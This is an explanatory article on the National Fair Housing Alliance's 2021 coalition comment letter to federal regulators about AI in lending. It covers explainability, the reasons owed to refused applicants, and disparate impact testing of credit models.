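# The National Fair Housing Alliance's comments on the 2021 federal request for information on AI in financial services

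## The 2021 request for information and the letter that answered it

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) is a civil rights organization in Washington, D.C., that works against discrimination in housing and lending. On March 31, 2021, five US financial regulators published a request in the Federal Register, *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They asked the public how banks and other lenders use artificial intelligence (AI) and whether the rules needed clarifying. NFHA led a coalition that replied with a 45-page letter of the same title (2021), dated July 1, 2021. The letter's 44 signatories wanted regulators to treat discrimination as a risk of the model itself, one that lenders must test for and explain and that regulators must supervise.

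### What the agencies asked

The five agencies divide oversight of American banks and lenders. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve Board and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervise banks with state charters, and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) supervises credit unions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces consumer law at the largest banks and at many nonbank lenders.

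Supervision, unlike ordinary law enforcement, goes on whether or not anyone suspects an offence. Examiners inspect a bank's books, policies and models, and rate how well it complies with consumer law. When they find a weakness, they can issue a Matter Requiring Attention, directing the bank to fix it, or agree on a nonpublic memorandum of understanding with the bank. Agencies can escalate to public enforcement action. If an agency has reason to believe that a lender has engaged in a pattern or practice of discrimination, it must refer the matter to the Justice Department. Because much of this happens in private, banks rely on published guidance to know what examiners will look for. One purpose of the 2021 request was to find out whether the agencies should publish more guidance on AI.

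In the request, the agencies listed six uses of AI that financial institutions were exploring: flagging unusual transactions such as possible fraud, running chatbots and tailoring marketing, informing credit decisions, checking other risk models, reading text such as complaints and legal documents, and detecting cyberattacks. The credit decisions sometimes drew on "alternative data", such as the cash flowing through an applicant's bank account. The agencies thought AI could make underwriting (the decision whether to lend and on what terms) faster, cheaper and more accurate, and could help lenders extend credit to people whom older methods had left out.

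Many of the dangers, they thought, were the same as for any other software. They singled out three areas where AI might be harder to manage:

- **Explainability.** Some systems give no clear account of how they turn inputs into outputs, either in general or for one person. Managers then cannot easily judge whether the design is sound, and auditors cannot easily check whether it is lawful.
- **Data usage.** A machine learning system finds patterns in past data, often without a human to supply the context. If the data are biased or incomplete, the system may repeat the fault or enlarge it.
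- **Dynamic updating.** Some systems change themselves as new data arrive, so the system that a reviewer approved in January may not be the one making decisions in June.

The agencies then asked seventeen numbered questions, five of them about fair lending. In question 11 they asked what techniques could check an AI credit model against the fair lending laws, and what limits those techniques have. Question 12 was about the risk of bias and ways to reduce it. In question 13 they asked whether model risk management, which banks already use to catch faulty models, helps or hinders a fair lending review. Question 14 was about cases in which the tool a bank uses to look for discrimination is itself an AI model. Question 15 was about the reasons a lender must give a refused applicant, and whether the existing regulation was clear enough when a machine had made the decision.

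The agencies said they worried that a lender might struggle to verify that an opaque model complies with the law. *As banks push AI, worry about worsening inequality follows* (Roll Call, 2021) quoted an interviewee who thought that controversy over "Big Data" had probably helped to prompt the request. He added that without clearer guidance on fair lending, some institutions might hold back from using the technology fully. Civil rights groups were therefore not alone in wanting guidance, though the two camps wanted different things from it.

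Comments were due by June 1, 2021. In the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Comment Letter*, six banking and securities trade groups asked for thirty more days because each bank needed to coordinate across many business units to answer properly. The agencies agreed, and on May 17 they announced an extension to July 1 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period on request for information on artificial intelligence*, 2021). The Federal Register published the notice of the extension (2021) on May 24.

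### What the fair lending laws forbid

The signatories used "fair lending laws" to mean two federal statutes, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and the Fair Housing Act. ECOA covers nearly all lending, including loans to businesses, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules for applying it. The Fair Housing Act covers housing, including mortgages. Both forbid discrimination on grounds such as race, national origin, religion and sex.

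Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of one of these characteristics. A lender commits it by lowering an applicant's score because she is a woman, or by doing so through a close proxy, which is a variable that predicts mainly because it stands in for the protected characteristic.

Disparate impact requires no such intent. It occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group and either serves no legitimate need or has a less discriminatory alternative. Suppose a lender refuses every mortgage below $150,000. The rule doesn't refer to race, but if Black applicants tend to seek smaller loans, it will exclude a larger share of them. The lender may reply that small loans cost nearly as much to process as large ones and earn less. The question is then whether a lower minimum or a modest fee would meet that need with less harm.

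NFHA turned this into a three-step test for models in its webinar slides, *RFI on Use of AI by Financial Institutions* (2021). Does the model produce disproportionately bad outcomes for a protected group? Does it advance a legitimate business interest? Could changes to it reduce the disparity and still serve that interest? NFHA also points out in the slides that disparate impact can arise even when a model contains no protected characteristic or proxy and works "the same" for all groups. Deleting race from the data therefore addresses only part of the legal problem.

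This is how the signatories described the law in 2021. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a final rule that eliminates disparate impact under ECOA. NFHA and others sued on May 27 to have a court set the rule aside, according to Relman Colfax's *NFHA versus Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), an account by the plaintiffs' law firm.

### Who wrote the letter

NFHA had experience of the subject from litigation as well as lobbying. With several of its members and other civil rights groups, it had sued Facebook for letting advertisers of housing, jobs and credit choose their audiences by characteristics such as race and gender. A 2019 settlement required the company to change its advertising system.

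Several of the people behind the letter had already appeared together at a House hearing on May 7. The witness list (U.S. House of Representatives, 2021) includes Lisa Rice, NFHA's president; Stephen Hayes, a partner at the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax; and Kareem Saleh, founder of the company FairPlay. All three also spoke at NFHA's webinar on June 17, alongside colleagues from NFHA and FairPlay and a speaker from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The webinar slides include a link to a draft and an invitation for organizations to sign by June 30, the day before the deadline.

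Forty-four organizations signed the letter. National Fair Housing Alliance's *Leading Civil Rights, Consumer, and Technology Advocates Urge the Federal Financial Regulators* (2021), the accompanying press release, lists them all. They include national bodies such as the ACLU, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund and the National Consumer Law Center, more than a dozen local fair housing groups, and a few technology organizations. The fullest account of who did the work is *Comment Letters*, from the Chicago-based Woodstock Institute, one of the signatories. It names eleven leaders, among them NFHA, FairPlay AI, the ACLU and the digital rights group Upturn. Relman Colfax, the research organization FinRegLab and the consultancy BLDS also helped to lead but did not sign.

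Some of these participants had money at stake. Two signatories, FairPlay AI and SolasAI, sell fairness testing to lenders, and the letter calls for lenders to do more of it. Relman Colfax advises financial institutions on fair lending. According to ACCFSL's professional biography *Stephen F. Hayes*, Hayes led the fair lending monitorship of a lender that uses AI models, and the letter cites a monitoring report by his firm as an authority on testing. These interests don't make the legal argument wrong, and a coalition of advocates needed people who had tested models. But the letter opens by describing its signatories as "civil rights, consumer, technology, and other advocacy organizations", which is a poor description of two vendors, and it doesn't mention their commercial interest.

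NFHA seems not to have filed a separate letter. FDIC's *Request for Information and Comment* page (2021) lists 49 comments. The joint letter is number 31, under the name "AI Blindspot and 43 other organizations" because AI Blindspot comes first alphabetically. Four of the co-signers also filed their own comments, but NFHA is not listed by name. The list covers only the FDIC's files, though the five agencies had encouraged people to write to them jointly. NFHA also treats the joint letter as its own, citing it simply as an NFHA comment letter in *Request for Information on AI Risks and Modernization in Financial Services* (2026), a comment to the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee.

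### Old law, new machines

The letter's main thesis is that ECOA, the Fair Housing Act and the agencies' existing examination procedures already supply a framework for judging AI lending models, and that the agencies could act on it at once. The signatories thought lenders lacked a clear statement of how the agencies would apply that framework. They complained that the agencies had been "in learning mode for some time". They particularly criticized the CFPB for favoring flexibility for innovators over firm guidance on civil rights. They praised the Federal Trade Commission, which had recently warned companies to hold themselves accountable for their AI before the commission did.

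This position is somewhat strained, because a lender might ask why a new policy statement, and perhaps a new regulation, is needed if current law already covers AI. The signatories answered that a legal standard can be settled while its application remains unclear. Their letter discusses, for example, techniques for making a model fairer that use data on race or sex during training but not when the finished model scores an applicant. The signatories saw a strong policy reason to allow this but conceded that no regulatory guidance addressed whether it counts as disparate treatment. Because their argument relied on Regulation B, it was also vulnerable to any change in that regulation, a weakness that became clear only later.

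The signatories cited the AI regulation that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 as a more comprehensive model. It would have classed systems that judge creditworthiness as high-risk and imposed duties on data quality, human oversight and monitoring after release. The signatories wanted US regulators to go further by reviewing lenders' self-assessments and having lenders publish as much of them as possible, on the model of the mortgage data that lenders already disclose.

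The signatories base their case for urgency on history. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal emergency agency, drew maps that graded neighborhoods by desirability, with race as a fundamental factor. The grades drew on the opinions of leading real estate professionals, which the signatories call racist. The corporation labeled communities of color "hazardous", shaded them red and assigned them a lower value. The word "redlining", for restricting credit in such places, comes from this practice. According to the signatories, the Federal Housing Administration then adopted the maps as a basis for deciding which mortgages to insure, which made these opinions, now recorded as data, part of a national underwriting standard.

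They argued that AI can repeat this sequence because the records it learns from still reflect the old one. Mainstream lenders cluster in predominantly White areas, while payday lenders and check cashers cluster in Black and Latino ones and often do not report payments to the credit bureaus. A borrower who repays a payday loan on time may therefore have no record of it for a model to count in their favor. The signatories raised a similar concern about home values, citing a 2018 Brookings Institution study in which homes in majority-Black neighborhoods were valued 23 percent lower than homes in mostly White ones, after accounting for house features and nearby amenities.

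The parallel is closer in mechanism than in law. The mapmakers used race openly, which would plainly be illegal today as disparate treatment. A modern credit model normally leaves race out, so the history is mostly relevant to disparate impact claims, which a lender can defend against by showing a legitimate need for the practice. The signatories also warned that AI "could overshadow even the devastation" of the earlier policies. They gave no estimate of future harm, and the comparison is best read as a warning about scale.

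### What the signatories asked for

They wanted the agencies to read the comments and then immediately publish an action plan. It might include a white paper, policy statements, examination procedures or a proposed regulation. The most specific item was a joint policy statement on AI, and the letter sets out ten things that it should do:

1. Define "model risk" to include discriminatory or inequitable outcomes for consumers.
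2. Describe the risks that lenders should know about and control.
3. Set standards for lenders' fair lending risk assessments, with testing from a model's conception through its use, and with records of the training data, the alternatives considered and the method for producing adverse action notices (the notices that tell refused applicants why).
4. Make clear that independent staff or a third party should carry out those assessments.
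5. Explain the metrics and methods by which the agencies will judge compliance.
6. Require lenders to keep the data, code and other information that the agencies need for a review.
7. Set explainability standards that let agencies, consumers, advocates and auditors understand a system's decisions.
8. Commit the agencies to testing for fair lending risk themselves, including disparate impact, less discriminatory alternatives, the quality of the training data and the validity of what the model tries to predict.
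9. Open to the public, as far as possible, detailed information about lenders' AI, lenders' assessments of it and the agencies' own reviews.
10. Give examples of best practice.

Some of these points would be much harder to carry out than others. The agencies could supply definitions and examples in a few pages. Point 8 needs specialist staff, whom the signatories urged the agencies to start hiring at once, and point 9 is in tension with the confidentiality of bank examinations. Besides the policy statement, the signatories asked for public research, the release of more anonymized loan data, fair lending training for regulators and technology companies, and more diverse teams at both.

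The second half of the letter gives detailed answers to all but three of the seventeen questions: number 7 on cybersecurity, number 9 on community institutions and number 10 on AI from third parties. Leaving out cybersecurity makes sense for a coalition of civil rights groups. The other two omissions matter more because small banks are most likely to buy a model from a vendor, as the agencies had noted, and may have little insight into how it works. Under question 13, the signatories added that a lender must review a vendor's model for fair lending compliance, even if the lender has to modify its usual process. They did not explain how a small bank could search for a less discriminatory version of a model that it did not build and cannot inspect.

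## Explaining a model's decisions and the reasons given to refused applicants

ECOA requires a bank to tell the applicants it refuses why it refused them, or that they may ask for the reasons, even if the bank cannot inspect its vendor's model. Under Regulation B, the reasons must be specific and must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, so a lender can't simply write that an applicant fell short of a qualifying score. The signatories made this duty central to their answer to the agencies' first three questions. They also argued that lenders need to understand their models to detect discrimination.

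### Understanding a model and understanding a decision

The signatories used "explainability" for explaining how a model reached one person's result, and "interpretability" for explaining how it works across a whole population. In the request, as published in the Federal Register, the agencies called both "explainability", the first local and the second global. A lender can have either without the other. It may know that card balances matter most across all its applicants but not know why one applicant got a low score. Or it may have a tool that supplies plausible reasons for every refusal, without noticing that the model relies heavily on where people live.

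The signatories also pointed out that people tend to explain their decisions by causes, while a machine learning model finds associations, such as a feature that borrowers who defaulted in the past tended to share. An applicant who is given a reason taken from the model therefore learns what affected her score, which may not be anything that makes her less likely to repay.

The signatories' argument for interpretability follows the order of a fair lending case. Suppose a model lowers the scores of people who shop at certain stores. If shopping there is a proxy for race, the lender may be committing disparate treatment but may be unable to find out without knowing how the model uses the variable. If the model disproportionately harms one group, the lender must show a legitimate need, which is hard to do for a variable whose role it doesn't understand. It would then struggle to find a less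 discriminatory version, because it wouldn't know what to change. The signatories conceded that a lender can usually measure the disparity without understanding the model, by comparing results between groups.

Some of this overstates the need to look inside the model. A lender can check from outside whether a variable still predicts default among applicants of the same race. If it doesn't, it was probably a proxy for race. But this check needs data on race, and the Bank Policy Institute (2021), which represents the largest banks, noted that Regulation B generally bars lenders from collecting such data outside mortgage lending. Testing variables one at a time also misses combinations, which is where interpretability matters most. The National Consumer Law Center (2021), an advocacy group for low-income consumers, warned that a powerful model can turn many neutral-looking inputs into substitutes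 for a protected characteristic.

The point about legitimate need is weaker. Elsewhere in the letter, the signatories wrote that ordinary validation helps establish a model's business purpose by showing that it meets its performance standards. An opaque model can pass that test, so their objection applies better to single variables than to the model as a whole.

The argument for explainability is that the law requires accurate reasons for a refusal, and a lender that cannot explain individual results cannot give them. The OCC had already written in 2019 that bank managers should be able to explain and defend their underwriting and modeling decisions, so this was not a new standard for AI.

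### Should lenders give up models they cannot explain?

The signatories concluded that lenders should not use models whose fair lending risks they cannot reasonably assess, both across a population and for individual consumers. The Bank Policy Institute opposed "any overarching requirement" for explainability, which it thought would stifle innovation. It wanted the standard to vary with the risk, so that a model for processing documents would need less explaining than one for consumer lending. It argued by analogy that if an algorithm detected cancer more accurately than doctors, ignoring its results would be a lost opportunity, even if there were no specific explanation for them.

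The analogy fits lending poorly. A patient gains from an accurate diagnosis even if nobody can explain it, and further tests can confirm it, but a refused borrower gains nothing from the refusal and usually cannot show that she would have repaid. The institute accepted that explanations are crucial and legally required where a model affects individual consumers. It reported that banks may reject a customer-facing model as too complex even when they can explain its most important drivers, and it called this caution appropriate. Although this is a trade group's description of its own members, it means that the two sides held similar positions on credit decisions.

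The institute and the signatories were further apart on models used alongside the credit decision. The institute thought AI could be instrumental in catching fraud, but acknowledged that customers may have payments rejected or accounts frozen with little explanation. It said that models for marketing new products need "some level of explainability" so that banks can check for fairness. The signatories' rule would presumably require more, at least for advertising credit, which the fair lending laws cover. How much more would depend on how the agencies defined "reasonably", which the signatories left to them.

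The signatories cited a May 2021 survey, Solomon Radley's *The State of Responsible AI*, to show that the problem was widespread. In it, 65 percent of companies could not explain specifically how their AI reached its decisions or predictions, and 68 percent said they had insufficient mechanisms for complying with existing regulations. These figures are weak evidence about lenders. The letter describes the respondents only as "companies" and gives neither their number nor their industries, so some may use AI for purposes that lending law doesn't cover, such as sales forecasting. FICO, which sells credit scores and analytics software, hosts the survey on its website and stands to gain if companies worry about the subject. The survey suggests that many companies adopted AI before they could explain it, but it doesn't measure how many credit applicants received inaccurate reasons.

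### Regulation B's two methods

Regulation B's official commentary gives two example methods that a lender using a credit scoring system can follow to choose the reasons it gives a refused applicant. In both, the lender identifies the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. The average can be that of all applicants, or only of those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. The lender may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

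The choice between the two can change the answer. Here is an invented applicant, scored on two factors:

| | Credit history | Card balances |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant's points | 12 | 25 |
| Average of all applicants | 30 | 40 |
| Her shortfall against all applicants | 18 | 15 |
| Average of applicants just above the pass mark | 20 | 38 |
| Her shortfall against those applicants | 8 | 13 |

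Her main problem is her credit history if the lender compares her with all applicants, but her card balances if it compares her with people who only just passed. The commentary allows either answer. With two factors, the lender might well list both, and the choice of comparison would affect only their order, but with forty it could determine which ones the lender tells her about.

The signatories doubted both methods. They thought an applicant's large shortfall on a factor, compared with all applicants, might be weak evidence that improving it would get her approved or that she could feasibly improve it. They also thought an average score for each factor might be meaningless in an AI model. Any method with "substantially similar" results could have the same faults.

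The first objection confuses usefulness with accuracy. The applicant can pay down her cards but can't quickly lengthen her credit history, so her card balances are the more useful reason to give, but that doesn't make them the more accurate one. Regulation B requires a lender to disclose a principal reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness, and it doesn't require the reason to be something she can change. The signatories recognized that helping people improve their prospects was a further goal, beyond the scope of the request.

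Their second, more serious objection is that some factors lower a score only in combination. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and a typical applicant scores 70. High card balances alone leave the score at 70, and so does a recent change of job, but the two together lower it to 40. Neither factor has points of its own, so no shortfall can be calculated for either one.

### Explanations after the fact

For models like this, lenders can use what the agencies called "post-hoc" methods, which interpret a model's outputs rather than its design. The Bank Policy Institute reported that some banks and vendors were already using them to find the reasons to give in notices to refused applicants. It named several methods, including LIME and SHAP.

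LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, makes many small changes to an applicant's details, records how the score responds and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula describes the model only for applicants similar to that one, and it depends partly on the size of the changes.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) starts from a typical score and replaces the typical details with the applicant's own, one at a time. It averages the change each detail makes across every possible order, or approximates that average. In the example above, whichever factor is replaced second accounts for the whole 30-point fall, so each gets an average of 15 points.

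The sum is correct but easy to misread. Paying down her cards would bring the applicant's score from 40 back to 70, and she would pass, but she might conclude from the sum that her score would rise only to 55, which is still a refusal. Even with its more sophisticated mathematics, SHAP requires the lender to choose a reference group, as Regulation B's methods do. For the simple points system in the table, SHAP would rank credit history first if the reference group were all applicants, and card balances first if it were applicants just above the pass mark.

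In 2021, hardly anyone would vouch for these explanation tools in general. The Bank Policy Institute said that no single technique worked for every use, that research was still active and that people who didn't understand a method's assumptions could misinterpret its results. It concluded that the agencies should not require or endorse particular tools. A colleague from the National Consumer Law Center helped judge a "tech sprint" that the CFPB held in October 2020 to find better ways of notifying refused applicants. The center said it was unclear whether the projects could recover the real reasons for a machine learning model's decision. The signatories wanted the agencies to develop the expertise to test explanation methods themselves, which was one of their more practical requests given how little agreement there was.

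A lender can also avoid the problem by building a model simple enough to explain directly, as the institute noted, though the model may lose some accuracy.

### Was the regulation clear enough?

The signatories answered question 15, about the notices, by asking the CFPB to update Regulation B and its commentary to make clear that a method which doesn't reliably return "sensible and accurate results" does not comply. They also wanted the bureau to state immediately that the complexity of AI doesn't excuse a lender from giving accurate reasons.

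The National Consumer Law Center, which had signed the joint letter, gave a different answer in its own letter. It said that the requirements needed no further clarification and that lenders must "reengineer" any opaque model that fails to meet them. The two positions are compatible if the duty is clear but the methods are outdated. They imply different strategies, however, because asking for a new regulation risks suggesting that the old one leaves room for doubt.

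The center also said the notices matter for civil rights because they let applicants correct errors and learn how to apply successfully. A pattern of similar reasons given to similar people can also alert fair housing groups to possible discrimination. The center quoted a 1976 Senate report in which the committee expected lenders to be less likely to discriminate if they knew they would have to explain their decisions. An inaccurate explanation would defeat all of these purposes, perhaps without anyone noticing.

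Lenders had more practical worries. The Mortgage Bankers Association (2021) said that an AI model may refuse an applicant because of factors that seem meaningless to her, and that the principal reason for a refusal one day may matter less later as the model learns. The association thought these problems made it particularly hard to give reasons that would help people improve their credit. It asked for new sample notices covering the factors AI systems commonly use. The Bank Policy Institute wanted the CFPB to turn an earlier staff blog post about the regulation's flexibility into more formal guidance.

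### From flexibility to a warning, and back

In that post, the July 2020 *Innovation spotlight*, CFPB staff emphasized that the rules had "built-in flexibility". A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor hurt an application, or how a factor in a credit score relates to creditworthiness, and it does not have to choose its reasons from any particular list. The staff also advertised policies that let lenders try out new disclosures with some legal protection.

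The signatories complained, a little unfairly, that the post showed no strong commitment to making lenders obey the law. The staff had repeated that reasons must be accurate, and had described the flexibility as useful where the lender already knows the key reasons. They had also noted that the commentary's example methods dated from 1982 and might not suit AI, and had listed the accuracy of explanation tools as a question to explore. The signatories raised some of the same doubts a year later. But the staff had not addressed the most important case, which was what a lender should do if it couldn't find the reasons.

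On May 26, 2022, the CFPB stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must still give specific reasons for refusing credit when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. The law firm Cooley explained in *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) that merely using a model may break the law if the lender can't say why it refused someone. The CFPB also added a note to the 2020 post calling it an "incomplete description" of the requirements.

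This was very close to the clarification that the signatories had requested eleven months earlier, and the opposite of what the Bank Policy Institute had wanted. The timing doesn't show that the letter caused it. The signatories didn't get everything they asked for, because a circular can't amend a regulation or its official commentary, and the 1982 methods stayed in place.

In September 2023, the CFPB addressed Regulation B's sample forms in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023). The forms include a checklist of common reasons for denying credit, and lenders using AI wanted to know if they could rely on it. In many circumstances they could not, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), a legal news site's summary. If no item on the list accurately describes the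 reason, the lender has to write its own. The mortgage bankers had asked for a longer list, but this guidance meant lenders could rely less on any list.

The CFPB withdrew the first of these circulars, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), on May 12, 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's online library. Both circulars relied on ECOA and Regulation B, which still require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons. A lender that treated the withdrawal as permission to send vague notices would be taking a considerable legal risk.

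Lenders and applicants no longer have a formal statement from the CFPB that complexity is no excuse. The bureau's web archive still contains an informal one, in the note above the 2020 post. In that note, the CFPB tells readers that lenders may not use technology for which they cannot provide accurate reasons, and refers them to the circular it has since withdrawn.

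## Testing lending models for disparate impact

An applicant who receives accurate reasons for a refusal learns what lowered her score, but not whether the model refuses people of her race more often than others, because that only shows up across many applications. The signatories wanted lenders to test credit models for such disparities before using them and regularly afterwards, following the three steps of a disparate impact case.

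### From a disparity to an alternative

Suppose a lender's model approves 60 percent of White applicants and 42 percent of Black applicants. The first step is to decide whether this disparity is large enough to pursue. The "adverse impact ratio" is 42 divided by 60, or 0.70. Employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, but Regulation B never set a threshold for credit. The Bank Policy Institute listed three other measures that banks may use and said there was no standard practice for this kind of testing. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. If a lender approves 98 percent of one group and 96 percent of another, the ratio is 0.98, well above 0.80, but the lender refuses the second group twice as often.

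The lender also has to know which applicants are Black. Outside mortgage lending it generally can't ask, so banks estimate race from surnames and addresses, often with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. This gives each applicant a probability of belonging to a racial group, and errors in those probabilities carry over into the measured disparity. According to the institute, the tests typically cover only one or two protected groups.

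In the second step, the lender has to show that the model serves a legitimate need, normally by showing that it predicts default. The third step is to ask whether a change to the model would shrink the disparity and still serve that need. Machine learning makes the most difference in this third step, because a lender can now generate many models that predict about equally well but approve different people.

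The dispute in 2021 was mostly about who should judge the results of these steps. The banks' representatives didn't object to any of the steps. The institute said that banks already ran statistical tests for disparate impact and checked whether changes to a model would reduce it "without undermining model performance".

### Where the disparities come from

Black and Latino Americans are more likely than White or Asian Americans to have no credit record, or one too thin to score, so a model has less data about them. The National Fair Housing Alliance added in its webinar slides that a lender may never find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A model trained only on approved borrowers can therefore repeat the mistakes of whoever approved them.

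Even complete data can reflect the effects of past discrimination, as low home valuations in majority-Black neighborhoods may. Collecting more of the same data would not solve that problem.

Proxies are a third source. The signatories gave zip codes and language preference as examples, and the slides add telephone area codes and the number of times a person has divorced. Excluding obvious proxies may not be enough because a model can form new ones by combining variables, as the Bank Policy Institute also acknowledged.

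The signatories were cautiously hopeful about alternative data. They thought records of cash flow through a bank account could help people with thin credit files, but that online searches, social media and the college a person attended could easily become proxies. The institute made nearly the same distinction. It considered cash flow and bill payments appropriate because they reflect a consumer's financial health, and warned that social media data may correlate with class or culture.

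A lender can introduce bias through a model's design even if the data are sound. One lender might define a good customer as someone who never pays late, and another as someone who eventually repays in full. If one group's incomes are less steady, the first definition will count against more of its members, although they may repay just as much. The signatories also described feedback loops, in which a system shows a credit advertisement mainly to men, records that men click on it, and then shows it to more men.

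### Ways to build a fairer model

The letter describes three types of technical remedies. Pre-processing corrects the training data, for instance by giving more weight to groups with few records. In-processing changes the training to optimize accuracy within a limit on unfairness. Post-processing keeps the model unchanged and adjusts its results, for instance by reversing some decisions close to the approval cutoff.

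All of these methods have drawbacks. The signatories cited research in which in-processing met a fairness standard at the time of lending but eventually hurt the people it was meant to help, as can happen when a lender approves borrowers who then default and damage their credit. Post-processing is easy to add to a model whose internals the lender cannot access, but it can reduce accuracy more than the alternatives do, and it often requires the lender to use race or sex when scoring each applicant.

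Lenders also have simpler options. If many Black applicants score just below the pass mark, lowering it slightly may reduce the disparity at little cost. A lender can also switch to another type of algorithm, change its settings, or replace variables that contribute heavily to the disparity. The signatories pointed out that lenders had replaced variables in this way for decades.

A method's long use does not prove that it works well on complex models. Researchers at Stanford University and FinRegLab, which had helped with the letter, later compared the approaches on consumer credit data. They found that dropping variables worked poorly, while automated searches produced a wider choice of models with smaller disparities and little loss of accuracy.

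In *Opportunities for the CFPB and FHFA to Reduce Discrimination in Financial Services* (2024), the National Community Reinvestment Coalition and four companies that sell such searches (Zest AI, Upstart, Stratyfy and FairPlay) also argued that a comprehensive search is very difficult without machine learning. They cited Zest AI's report that its models had helped lenders approve 49 percent more Latino applicants and 41 percent more Black applicants at the same level of risk. These figures show wider access to credit, but not necessarily a smaller disparity, which also depends on how many more White applicants the lenders approved.

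### May a lender use race to train a model?

The signatories left it to the agencies to decide whether a lender may legally use data on race or sex during training, as pre-processing and in-processing do.

The argument for letting lenders train a model to reduce racial disparities is that the finished model treats two applicants with the same finances identically, whatever their race. A lender that compares two models' approval rates by race before choosing one has also taken race into account, and disparate impact law seems to require that comparison. The argument against is that the lender has set the model's internal weights partly because of their racial effects. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employment case, the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out promotion exam results because too few Black candidates had done well. Setting up a fair process in advance is different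 from cancelling results people have already earned, but a cautious lawyer might not want to rely on that difference.

The Bank Policy Institute said banks did not use some methods that could reduce bias because the methods "would require consideration of prohibited bases". Changing a model's settings or variables avoids part of this problem because the lender needs race data only to evaluate the finished versions.

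### How much accuracy should a lender give up?

Suppose the lender searches for alternatives to model A and finds model B:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 60% | 59% |
| Black applicants approved | 42% | 47% |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 0.780 | 0.775 |

The signatories proposed a rule for this choice. Lenders already set a tolerance, as part of ordinary model risk management, for how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its development data. If an alternative model reduces the disparity and loses no more performance than that, the lender should, "at a minimum", adopt it. Here the tolerance is 0.010 and model B loses 0.005, so the lender should switch. For every thousand applicants from each group, it would then approve ten fewer White applicants and fifty more Black applicants.

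The rule is appealing because it applies lenders' own standards to them. A lender that would ignore a drop of 0.010 from another source can't easily call a drop of 0.005 unacceptable when it comes from reducing discrimination. But a lender could tolerate some loss and still object to adding more deliberately, just as a shop that expects to lose 1 percent of its glasses to breakage would object to breaking another 1 percent on purpose.

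Accuracy is also a crude measure of what the lender loses. Model B makes five more mistakes per thousand predictions. If all five are refusals of people who would have repaid, the lender loses some interest, but if all five are $10,000 loans that default, it could lose up to $50,000.

The rule would also need a fixed baseline. If the lender adopts model B and then measures next year's alternatives against it, performance could drop by another 0.010 at each review until the model was much worse than the original. A lender could also set a very narrow tolerance to avoid changing anything, although more of its models would then fail their routine checks.

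The biggest gap in the signatories' rule is how long the lender must search, because the rule only covers alternatives the lender has already found. The lender may have found model B after trying two hundred versions, when trying five thousand would have turned up a model with the same accuracy and a ratio of 0.85. For linear models, a lender may be able to settle the question with the method in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024), which either finds a fairer linear model or certifies that none exists within the stated limits on performance. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas identified mathematical and computational limits on searches in general but found that these limits were weak. They also argued that a purely numerical definition of an alternative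 is inadequate, because a model that looks fairer on existing data may not be fairer on new applicants. They concluded that the law must rely on a standard of reasonableness. That seems right, but it doesn't give a lender a number of hours or models after which it can safely stop.

The Bank Policy Institute also objected, for lenders, that fair lending officers regularly had to choose between models with different disparities for different groups, and to weigh accuracy against fairness, with no guidance on either. It said examiners should not second-guess these choices until the agencies published guidance. The complaint was reasonable, and the signatories also wanted guidance. But the institute also urged the agencies not to create new expectations that might hinder the technology, and following both recommendations would have left banks as the main judges of their own choices.

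### Why some lenders prefer not to look

According to the signatories, some lenders were reluctant to test their models because they feared creating legal risk, especially when they had put a model into use without testing it first. This fear has some basis, because Regulation B protects the results of a self-test from disclosure only if the test creates new information, such as by sending people to pose as applicants. Statistical analysis of existing loan files is not protected, so a lender that finds a fairer model and doesn't adopt it may be creating evidence for a future plaintiff.

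The signatories called this reluctance to test a clear weakness in a lender's compliance system and wanted regulators to treat it as one. They also wanted regulators to consider good testing when dealing with violations, which would give lenders a reason to test. The Center for Responsible Lending (2021), a research and advocacy group that had also signed the joint letter, predicted that many companies would not test rigorously without oversight. The coalition and companies behind the 2024 letter thought some lenders still had a "see no evil, hear no evil" policy.

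Neither side said much in response to question 14, on using AI to detect discrimination. The signatories mostly discussed testing credit models in general. The Bank Policy Institute said that banks typically tested for discrimination with traditional statistics and had too little experience with AI tools to answer. It added that applying model risk management to these tests could make them less effective.

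### The evidence from mortgages

As evidence that algorithms discriminate, the signatories cited a University of California, Berkeley study by Bartlett, Morse, Stanton and Wallace, *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*. They reported that "certain algorithmic-based pricing systems" had overcharged Black and Latino borrowers by more than $765 million a year.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, guarantee many American mortgages against default and set their fee by the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Because the lender doesn't bear the risk of default, it has no risk-based reason to charge two borrowers in the same category different rates. In the 2019 working paper, Black and Latino borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more than other borrowers in the same category on loans to buy a home, and 0.036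 points more on refinancing. On a $200,000 mortgage, the larger difference is about $158 a year.

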